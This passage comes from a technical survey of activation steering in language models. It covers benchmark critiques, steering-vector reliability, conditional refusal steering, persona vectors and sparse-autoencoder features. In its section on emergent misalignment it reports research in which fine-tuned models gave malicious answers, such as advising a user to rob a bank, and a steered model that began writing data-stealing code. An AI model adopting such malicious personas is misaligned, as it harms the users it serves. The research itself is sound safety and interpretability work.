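Most of the concepts are narrow topics. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for taking its concepts from fine-grained SAE features without organizing them by domain or level of detail, and for sampling its instructions instead of designing them to test particular concepts. A high score means a method can insert a topic into an answer about something else. Developers more often want to change how a model behaves, such as by making it more honest or less eager to agree.

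Methods can rank differently on such tasks. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether steering could make Gemma 2 9B follow instructions about the format of an answer. The model complied 85.7% of the time with the instruction in the prompt, and 11.4% with neither the instruction nor steering. A trained fixed vector at one layer reached only 13.4%, although the same kind of vector had scored 0.633 on AxBench, slightly above LoRA. The single-layer version of PSR reached 66.1%. The test puts vectors at a disadvantage because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for the general instruction can't convey.

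The order was different again on three personality traits, including sycophancy. At the same level of coherence, trait expression on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 34.8 out of 100 with difference-in-means, 71.6 with prompting and 83.9 with A-PSR.

AxBench also measures little of the damage to abilities unrelated to the concept. It rates fluency and relevance but doesn't check whether the steered model can still do arithmetic or refuse a dangerous request. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for such damage with SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that include tests of knowledge, math, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They ran 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and, for each method with adjustable strength, recorded how the side effects grew as the strength increased.

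No method that edits hidden states beat prompting at expressing the concepts without causing more side effects, not even A-PSR, which beats prompting on AxBench. Stronger intended effects generally came with more damage. Methods with trained edits balanced the two better than methods that compute a direction without training. When requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the concept often still appeared, but the answers were less relevant and less fluent.

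These results depend on how Yang and colleagues combine many side effects into one number, and a developer who cares only about math could rank the methods differently. They also ran the most resource-intensive tests on only 50 concepts. Still, they fixed a weakness in AxBench by training on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and prompting again did best.

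The judge is another source of error. GPT-4o-mini wrote AxBench's training examples and steering prompts and then rated the answers, so it might favor text in its own style. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of Danish students rate some answers and found no clear sign that the judge favored any method, though the students were more generous than the judge on some of the scales. Jørgensen and Hansen also found plain mistakes by the judge. In one case, a model steered towards "cavalry" was asked to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". It started writing about a horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

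The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from two Gemma models released in 2024. Prompting's score rose more from the 2B model to the 9B model than the scores of LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1 did, and prompting kept a lead of more than 0.25 over the best vector on both Gemma 3 models. If that pattern continues, steering would fall even further behind prompting on today's strongest models. But Bao and colleagues saw the opposite trend, and we can't tell from AxBench alone which trend is right.

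## When is one direction in the hidden states enough?

AxBench averages its scores over hundreds of concepts, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a fixed vector will work for a particular behavior. Whether it works depends on how the model represents that behavior, and a developer can check much of this in advance.

### Three conditions and their tests

Let $m(x)$ be a model's preference for some behavior on the input $x$, for example the log-odds of an honest answer against a dishonest one. Adding a vector $v$ at a small strength $\alpha$ changes the preference to approximately

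$$m(x) + \alpha\, g(x)\cdot v,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the preference fastest. If $g(x)\cdot v$ is positive, steering works on that input. If it is negative, steering has the opposite effect, and a higher strength makes matters worse. A single vector should therefore be enough when the behavior varies along one direction, when that direction is similar across inputs, and when moving along it changes little else.

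To test whether the behavior varies along one direction, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, project the hidden states of positive and negative examples onto the line through the two groups' averages. They then measure how well the groups separate with the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups on the line and $\sigma$ is their typical spread. Suppose the averages are at 1 and −1 and both groups follow a normal distribution. With a spread of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and about 2% of the examples fall on the wrong side of zero. With a spread of 2, $d'$ is 1 and 31% do.

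The cosine between each training pair's difference and the steering vector measures how similar the direction is across inputs. For example, the differences $(4,1)$ and $(4,-1)$ average to a steering vector of $(4,0)$, and each has a cosine of 0.97 with it. The differences $(1,4)$ and $(1,-4)$ average to $(1,0)$, which points the same way, but each has a cosine of only 0.24 with it, so the direction describes neither pair well.

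A small training set inflates this measure, because each difference is part of the average. Even if $n$ differences of equal length are all perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their average, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. It is safer to compute the cosines on pairs that did not contribute to the vector.

To find out what else the vector disrupts, a developer has to test the model's unrelated abilities at the steering strength they plan to use. The tests should include multi-step problems, because steering can hurt performance on these far more than on multiple-choice questions.

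### How often steering has the opposite effect

The first two checks use only hidden states, so a developer should also steer the model on new inputs and count the failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues did this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. They computed difference-in-means vectors for the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the log-odds of the answer that shows the behavior being steered. They call its slope steerability. A slope of 1 means raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

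The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so adding the vector made the behavior less likely. An average can hide this. If steering raises the log-odds of the behavior by 2 on each of two questions and lowers them by 1 on a third, the average gain is 1, even though the third answer moved the wrong way.

The letters in front of the answers caused part of the problem. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter marked the behavior, but the vectors still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, such as B in the questions about corrigibility. Randomizing the letters balances the vector between them, but its effect on later layers may still depend on which letter the model has to produce. The letter and the choice between "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in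 others.

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were easier to steer with the original prompts tended to be easier with the modified ones too (rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen), though steerability was lower on average. The vectors transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the original and modified prompts. This is a drawback because developers often use steering to get behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

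Braun and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. Steering shifted the answer the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

They also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven increased the average preference for the behavior, and none was clearly best. But vectors for the same behavior from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. More data would not make these vectors more similar, because with 200 or more examples each kind of prompt already gives nearly the same vector every time. So a vector that works for honesty or corrigibility may be just one of several quite different vectors that work equally well.

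Datasets with well-separated groups and consistent differences were easier to steer and had fewer failures. Braun concludes in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering vectors fail when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, so other explanations are possible. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may be too small or of low quality, or may combine behaviors that the model represents separately. The same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the datasets probably explain much of the variation in how well steering works.

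These studies used older models and counted a single answer token. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Instead of difference-in-means, it used vectors that condense several examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms. These vectors are meant to make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt. A *function vector* adds the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. A *task vector* replaces the hidden state with one taken from a prompt that contains examples.

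The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given fraction of the accuracy the same model had with five examples in its prompt.

| Share of combinations that reached | 50% of that accuracy | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the scores, so even these figures are somewhat optimistic. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. For this type of vector, at least, success on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same recipe will work on another. It is still unclear how often difference-in-means has the opposite of the intended effect on recent models.

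### Persona vectors

A single direction suits personality traits, because a trait such as sycophancy can affect almost any answer in a similar way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. A developer supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure then generates responses with and without the trait and computes the difference-in-means vector. The developer can steer with this vector, and can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the hidden states lie along it.

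The method makes it easy to get a vector, but the vector doesn't always have a strong effect. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test on personality traits, difference-in-means scored about half as high as prompting. Persona vectors use the same subtraction, so a developer who can write an instruction for the trait should try prompting first. A vector is more useful for suppressing a trait that the model picked up in training, or for tracking one that nobody asked for.

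Fine-tuning can accidentally introduce a trait such as sycophancy, and the vector for that trait can help either during training or afterwards. Suppose the training data push the hidden states 3 units towards sycophancy. If the developer waits until after training, the weights already produce this shift, so the model needs an edit of −3 whenever it runs, with the side effects of steering.

The developer can instead add 3 units of the vector during training and remove it afterwards, so that the model runs without any edit to its hidden states. During training, the hidden states already contain the shift needed to fit the data, so training should change the weights less in that direction. This reasoning assumes that every example needs the same shift. If an example needs a shift of only 1 unit, training changes the weights to compensate by −2, and that change remains after the vector is removed.

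### Why stronger steering lowers quality

Part of the trade-off between strength and quality follows from the architecture. A transformer rescales each hidden state to a standard length before attention or an MLP reads it. A long steering vector therefore shrinks everything else in the state. If the vector is perpendicular to the state and $a$ times as long, the rescaling multiplies the original content by

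$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+a^2}},$$

and the vector makes up $a/\sqrt{1+a^2}$ of the standard length.

| Length of the vector relative to the state | Original content | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Doubling the relative length from 2 to 4 increases the vector's part by less than a tenth but almost halves the original content. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' curves, in which preference for a concept levelled off at high strengths while the model became less likely to give either of the expected answers.

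The calculation can't explain all the damage, because even a short vector can do harm if it overlaps with a direction that the task needs, such as the direction for number size that Liang and colleagues found. Lowering the edit's strength reduces both kinds of damage but also weakens the intended effect, so the remedies below mostly change where or when the edit applies.

### Steering only when a condition holds

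A vector that makes a model refuse requests is of little use if it also makes the model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector to decide when to steer. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), computes a *condition vector* $c$ from contrasting prompts, for example harmful and harmless ones, and compares it with the hidden state. In its basic form the rule is

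$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \dfrac{|c\cdot h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert} > \theta,\\[2ex] h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine between the state and the condition vector. A search over the training data sets the threshold $\theta$, the layer where the comparison is made, and whether to steer above or below the threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the method steered when the fraction at layer 7 was below 0.048.

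Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. A plain refusal vector increased refusals of both kinds. With the condition, refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed. These are the results for three of the models:

| Refusals in % | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
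| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The test was fairly easy for the detector. The harmful training prompts covered the same 45 categories as the benchmark used for testing, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. Requests that only sound dangerous would be harder to classify.

The condition can also work in reverse, so that a health assistant refuses everything that isn't about health. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from other subjects. For example, a model restricted to hate speech, which the researchers used as a test category, refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

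An on-off switch treats every input above the threshold alike. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a gate $p(h)$ between 0 and 1, which they apply separately to each token. For activation addition, their edit becomes

$$h \leftarrow h + p(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h + b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is now a trained vector and $b$ a trained constant. A token with a gate value of 0.1 receives a tenth of the full edit. The gate is a classifier that learns to distinguish texts with the unwanted behavior from texts that steering should leave alone. Nobody has labelled the individual tokens, so the researchers train it on the average hidden state of each text. In their tests on toxic language, the gate improved the balance between removing toxicity and preserving ability, and it outperformed CAST.

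For some tasks, the condition must also determine whether the steering vector is added or subtracted. Language models tend to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds plausible rather than whether it follows from the premises. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) used condition vectors to detect whether a model was processing a valid or an invalid argument, then subtracted the steering vector for valid arguments and added it for invalid ones. With a variant of CAST, this raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15 percentage points. A vector with a fixed sign could not make both corrections. The method depends heavily on the detector, which must already recover from the hidden states whether the argument is valid, and that is the question the model is meant to answer.

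All these methods can also fail when the detector makes a mistake. If it misses a harmful request, the model runs without steering, and if it flags a harmless one, the method applies the full edit anyway.

### Editing only the prompt

An edit at every generated token interferes with each step of the model's reasoning. Bao and colleagues avoid this by training vectors for only a few prompt tokens. To measure how much steering interferes with reasoning, they tested the model on a short version of the arithmetic test GSM8K, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, while steering it towards one of 50 unrelated concepts. The table's steering score is the 0-to-2 score from AxBench, measured on the same math problems.

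| | Accuracy in %, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Steering score, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | – | – | – |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Vector at every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Steering every token left the models almost unable to solve these problems. Editing four tokens preserved most of their ability, but on the two Gemma models the outputs also expressed the concept less well, so some of the improvement came from weaker steering. The prompt-only vector did better on both measures only on the 32B model, and it still lowered accuracy there by 19 points, compared with fewer than 4 for prompting.

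The vector did less damage to accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. On the 9B model, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 54.2% with the vector at every token and to 55.4% with the prompt-only vector, so restricting the edit made little difference. On the 32B model, accuracy was 41.1% with the vector at every token and 58.4% with the prompt-only vector. A developer who tested the 9B model only on knowledge questions would miss the main benefit of editing fewer tokens.

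Users can override prompt-only vectors more easily than vectors applied at every token. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the concept, vectors at every token were the hardest to override and prompting was the easiest. Reducing the strength of the full vectors to 80% or 50% did not remove the tradeoff between robustness and general ability. Developers also have to train a prompt-only vector. They can't apply an existing difference-in-means vector to four tokens, because the two kinds of edit work best with different directions.

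### Several directions at once

Adding a second vector at the same place doesn't make the edit more flexible. With fixed strengths, $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$ is another fixed vector, so it can combine two behaviors but still moves every state by the same amount.

The combination can correct for overlap. Suppose the unit vectors for warmth and agreement have a dot product of 0.6, and a developer wants to raise warmth by 5 units without changing agreement. Adding $5v_1$ would also raise agreement by 3. The developer needs strengths that satisfy

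$$\alpha_1 + 0.6\,\alpha_2 = 5, \qquad 0.6\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0,$$

which gives $\alpha_1 = 7.8$ and $\alpha_2 = -4.7$. The combined vector has a length of 6.25, a quarter more than the simple one, so part of the price is a larger disturbance. The equations also only fix the readings along the two vectors at the edited layer. They don't guarantee that the model's answers will be warmer and no more agreeable.

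*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how researchers extracted ten persona vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions of personality (extraversion and introversion, for example), and showed that they could combine traits by adding and subtracting the vectors. Stacked edits can interfere with each other, as Bartoszcze and colleagues warn, so each combination needs its own test.

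Several directions add flexibility when they apply in different places or under different conditions. CAST can attach a separate condition to each behavior. Vectors at different layers also add flexibility because the model performs non-linear computation between them. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, fixed vectors at every layer steered better than a vector at one layer, especially on the smaller model. A developer can also split a vector into sparse autoencoder features and keep only some of them.

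### When to replace the fixed vector

A developer may need more than a fixed vector when the right edit depends on the input. If the inputs fall into two recognizable groups, a condition that decides when to apply the vector may be enough. If the right amount or direction varies in more complicated ways, ReFT can learn an edit that depends on the hidden state. The simplest way to test whether a fixed vector is too restrictive is to train one and a ReFT edit on the same examples, tune both, and compare them on new inputs. If ReFT did much better, that would show the vector is too restrictive. Low cosine similarities between the training differences suggest the same thing but are weaker evidence.

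People usually recommend fine-tuning for new skills because they think a vector can only bring out what the model has already learned, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Wu, Arora and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on arithmetic, a fixed vector did clearly worse than LoReFT and LoRA. But Adila and colleagues trained fixed vectors at every layer, and these came fairly close to full fine-tuning on average. They tested skills that the models probably already had in part, so their results don't show whether a vector can teach something entirely new.

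A vector of a few kilobytes is too small to hold a large body of new facts, however well it is trained, so fine-tuning is the better choice for adding them.

Bao and colleagues showed that vectors for unrelated concepts can ruin multi-step arithmetic, but they did not train a vector to improve it, so their result does not rule out using vectors for long reasoning. LoReFT is also weak at arithmetic, so switching from a vector to ReFT may not be enough, and a developer who needs better calculation should include LoRA in the comparison.

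## When does steering by single features become necessary?

A developer who can describe a behavior and collect examples of it can compute or train a steering vector without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Advocates of steering by single features point to four situations where this may not be enough. The vector may include unwanted concepts as well as the target. Developers may not know which concept to look for, and so can't write contrasting examples. The edit may have to leave similar concepts unchanged. And an auditor may have to state what an edit changed.

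### Splitting a steering vector into features

An SAE writes each hidden state as a constant, a weighted sum of feature directions and an error. If researchers average this over the positive and the negative examples and subtract, the constant cancels. The difference-in-means vector becomes

$$v = \sum_i (\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-})\, d_i + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}),$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the average activities of feature $i$ on the two sets, $d_i$ is its direction, and the last bracket is the difference between the average errors.

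Suppose the features for honesty, formality and long answers have average activities of 4, 3 and 1 on the honest examples and 1, 1 and 2 on the dishonest ones. Subtracting the dishonest averages from the honest ones gives a vector with 3 units of honesty, 2 of formality and −1 of length. A researcher who wants only honesty can keep the first term and drop the other two. The result still carries some formality if the honesty and formality directions overlap.

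Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why giving a finished steering vector to an SAE's encoder and reading off the active features produces misleading answers. They computed a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B from 340 pairs of prompts and ran it through one of Google's public SAEs, then did the same with a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same, and the top one had an activation of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, so the list of features gave almost no information about corrigibility.

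The encoder's constants cause this. Hidden states contain a default component whatever the text, and the encoder learns constants that offset it. For the top feature, the constant was 86. Subtracting one set of hidden states from another removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making the resulting vector longer doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the default component.

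A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that an SAE's activations can't be negative, but a steering vector often has to push against a feature. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts *without* corrigibility. The encoder outputs zero for a feature the vector pushes against, and it can also activate the wrong feature. Two features in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting 5 units of the first also moves the vector 4.1 units in the direction of the second. The encoder therefore activated the second feature, although the prompts had rarely activated it.

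Earlier attempts fit this explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite work by Kharlapenko and colleagues in which vectors rebuilt by an SAE were much worse at making a model translate English into Spanish. According to a forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a team at Google DeepMind sometimes improved "wedding" and "anger" vectors by removing features that looked irrelevant.

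The formula above avoids both problems because it applies the SAE only to real hidden states and subtracts afterwards. Mayne and colleagues propose it but did not test it, and they warn that it requires two reconstructions per pair, which doubles the opportunity for error. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new SAE on steering vectors, with no constant in the decoder. This removes the mismatch between training data and input, but it means giving up the ready-made dictionary, so someone has to work out what each new direction means.

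### Do cleaner vectors steer better?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, SDCV, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. SDCV encodes the hidden states of all the examples, finds the $k$ features whose average activity differs most between the two sets, and zeroes the rest. It then decodes the states, adds the reconstruction errors back, and computes a difference-in-means vector or trains a linear probe as usual.

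They tried this on six behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, with 50 open-ended questions for each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the behavior. These are the averages over the six behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAE has 131,072 features:

| Success rate in points | Plain | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 2,000 | $k$ = 5,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
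| Difference-in-means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Difference-in-means gained at most 4 points, and the probe got worse at every setting. Zhao and colleagues present the results more favorably because they compare the plain vector with the best of the four values of $k$ for each behavior. They also mention margins of more than 10% for two behaviors, but their table shows 8 points for both, or four questions out of 50.

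They also found that amplifying the discarded features generally made steering worse, which they take as further evidence that noise is the problem. But they amplified some features as much as twelvefold, and adding that much of almost anything would probably hurt steering.

A more basic limitation of SDCV is that it can't remove a concept that reliably comes along with the target, which is the kind of mixture a developer should worry about most. The method removes small, scattered differences, but a large difference between the two sets doesn't mean that a feature belongs to the target. In the honesty example, formality has the second-largest difference, so SDCV with $k = 2$ would keep it and drop only the length of the answer.

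He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, select features more strictly. Their method, SRE, looks for features that are active on some positive prompts and on none of the negative ones, and for features with the opposite pattern. While the model runs, it edits the activities as follows:

$$z_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} z_j + k\,\bar z_j^{+} & \text{if } j \text{ is active only on positive prompts,}\\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is active only on negative prompts,}\\ z_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

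Here $k$ is the steering strength. All three features in the honesty example are active on both sides, so SRE would select other features. A single stray activation rules a feature out, so adding prompts can shrink the selection.

He et al. compared SRE with difference-in-means on Gemma 2 2B, using 200 prompts for each of three goals. They also steered toward all three goals at once by adding the vectors or combining the selected features.

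| | Unsteered | Difference-in-means, one goal | SRE, one goal | Difference-in-means, three goals | SRE, three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, % | 94.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Fairness score | 0.825 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| Truthfulness score | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.907 | 0.933 |
| Grammar errors per 100 tokens | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 |

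When steering toward one goal, the methods control the model about equally well, and the lead in refusals is only two prompts. But SRE damages the grammar less, and its lead in fairness grows when the model is steered toward three goals at once, as one would expect if whole vectors interfere with each other more than selected features do. SRE also does better in one printed example. Asked for a script to steal data, the model with the difference-in-means vector started writing Python and put its refusals inside the code, while the model with SRE plainly refused.

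Both methods start from the same labelled contrasts as the vectors they improve on. Neither study compared its method with a vector trained directly on the desired outputs, which is a much stronger baseline than difference-in-means. A developer who can name the unwanted concept has easier options, such as balancing the examples or subtracting a second vector. So a vector that mixes concepts is a reason to consider steering by features, but it makes them necessary only if nobody can identify the unwanted concept.

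### When nobody knows what to look for

The best example of that situation is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. For instance, the model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

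Training on wrong advice about cars had produced something like general malice, so it wasn't obvious which contrast to examine. Wang and colleagues therefore used an SAE to search for the difference. The SAE had 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. This is the same subtraction as in the formula for $v$, except that it compares two models instead of two sets of texts.

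They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 top-ranked features by adding the feature's direction at every token. For the most promising features, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, then kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. One feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", controlled misalignment best. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

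The features suggest that the model learned about malicious characters from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act like one of them. This would also explain why reinforcement learning causes the same problem, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. If the model has already learned the character, a little information may be enough to make the model act like it.

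The evidence for this account is good, but it doesn't establish that an SAE feature is the best way to control the behavior, because ranking, steering and filtering compare features only with one another. An obvious alternative is the average hidden state of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original on the same prompts. This vector might well control misalignment just as effectively, but it would have no label. It would combine thousands of small changes, some of them presumably about cars, and a researcher looking at its numbers would have no reason to think of a persona.

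In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. They also searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for the origin of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

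As that last step shows, researchers can also use features to search for texts. Once they have a feature that matters for a behavior, they can look for the texts that activate it and form a hypothesis about where the behavior came from. A plain vector can rank documents too, but if it mixes several concepts, the top-ranked documents will as well.

### Sparing the neighbors of a concept

The case for precision rests largely on three studies from 2024, all of them on models that are now old.

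In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) worked on a problem from Benchify, a software company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed unexpected inputs to a program. Benchify needed the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. The researchers trained SAEs on the hidden states that Llama 3.1 8B produced while processing Python code, which took about nine hours on one high-end graphics processor or the equivalent. They used SAE features to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away.

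In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, an informal series of forum posts, Marks calls this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the results hold up. He says the company had already tried better prompts and a second model to rewrite the answers. The task had so many instructions that changing the prompt to fix one problem caused another. The SAE features also beat directions from supervised probes that the researchers had trained on their own examples.

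Marks was surprised that steering gave finer control than a prompt, and guesses that larger models will simply follow instructions in a prompt. He also estimates about a 30% chance that the researchers were unlucky with their training examples for the probes. A commenter asked why they didn't let the model try again whenever its code contained a regular expression. They hadn't tested that, which is a serious omission because ordinary software can recognize regular expressions. The study shows that steering a feature can be convenient for a narrow task, but not that it was necessary.

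Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the study most often cited as evidence that feature steering is imprecise, tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's scores on general knowledge stayed roughly the same at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. Within the range, some features worked as hoped. For example, a feature for multiple perspectives reduced the bias score for age by 17% and for disability by 7%.

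Other features had effects that you wouldn't expect from their labels. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration feature changed it by only 3.9 points.

Anthropic did not compare features with steering vectors, so its study doesn't show whether vectors are more precise. In a small comparison with prompts, the side effects looked similar. The experiments also steered every token, including the question, which may have changed how the model understood it. Another 2024 study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports similar practical drawbacks for a feature that makes a model refuse requests.

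*Look Before You Steer* (2026) traces side effects to the overlap between feature directions. In a crowded part of the dictionary, steering one feature may also move the state along dozens of neighboring features. If 20 neighbors each have a dot product of 0.3 with the steered feature, a push of 10 units moves the state 3 units along each of them. The study finds that a crowded feature needs a weaker push than an isolated one to make the model refuse, if its neighbors are also connected to refusal. Crowded features therefore suit a developer who wants a strong effect, but not one who wants a narrow effect. A developer can measure the crowding from the dictionary alone, before steering.

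Unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model, would be the most demanding test of precision. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models unlearn biology that could help with weapons. They counted only multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, to exclude lucky guesses.

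They first studied one feature for evolution and natural selection, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero where it was active, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. When they set it to about −20, the model gave a particular wrong answer with equal confidence. The SAE never produces negative values by itself, so this edit is closer to disrupting the model than to deleting what it knows. As a control, they repeated the edit on other features that were active on the question. Some had no effect, and others caused a lot of unintended damage.

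At the same level of forgetting, editing 10 to 50 SAE features at once did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects than RMU, a fine-tuning technique for unlearning. However, the SAE edits disturbed the prediction of ordinary web text less.

In a further control, Farrell and colleagues used the original features to determine when to edit, but pushed the hidden state along the directions of random features. This was much less effective than using the original directions on Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well on the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the features mattered for detecting when to edit, and nearly any strong push at those moments would have produced the wrong answers.

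None of this measures whether the model kept its knowledge of legitimate biology closely related to the dangerous material. The questions about side effects covered American history, geography, computer science and human aging, and Farrell and colleagues claim minimal side effects only outside biology. A feature for natural selection isn't specific to weapons, so a biology student would probably have noticed the edit. A 2025 follow-up, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, gives a more favorable assessment of the method.

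Newer work tries to build features better suited to steering. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the features of one layer to predict the active features of the next, instead of just reconstructing the state. It also compares methods at strengths that change the model's output distribution by the same amount, which makes the test of precision fairer.

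### What an auditor can say

Edits made with a single feature, a fixed vector or LoReFT can all be recorded exactly. For a single feature, the record needs only a dictionary, a feature number and a value, from which anyone with the model can calculate what the edit added at every token. A fixed vector or a LoReFT edit takes a few thousand numbers to record, and the only thing a feature adds by comparison is a name.

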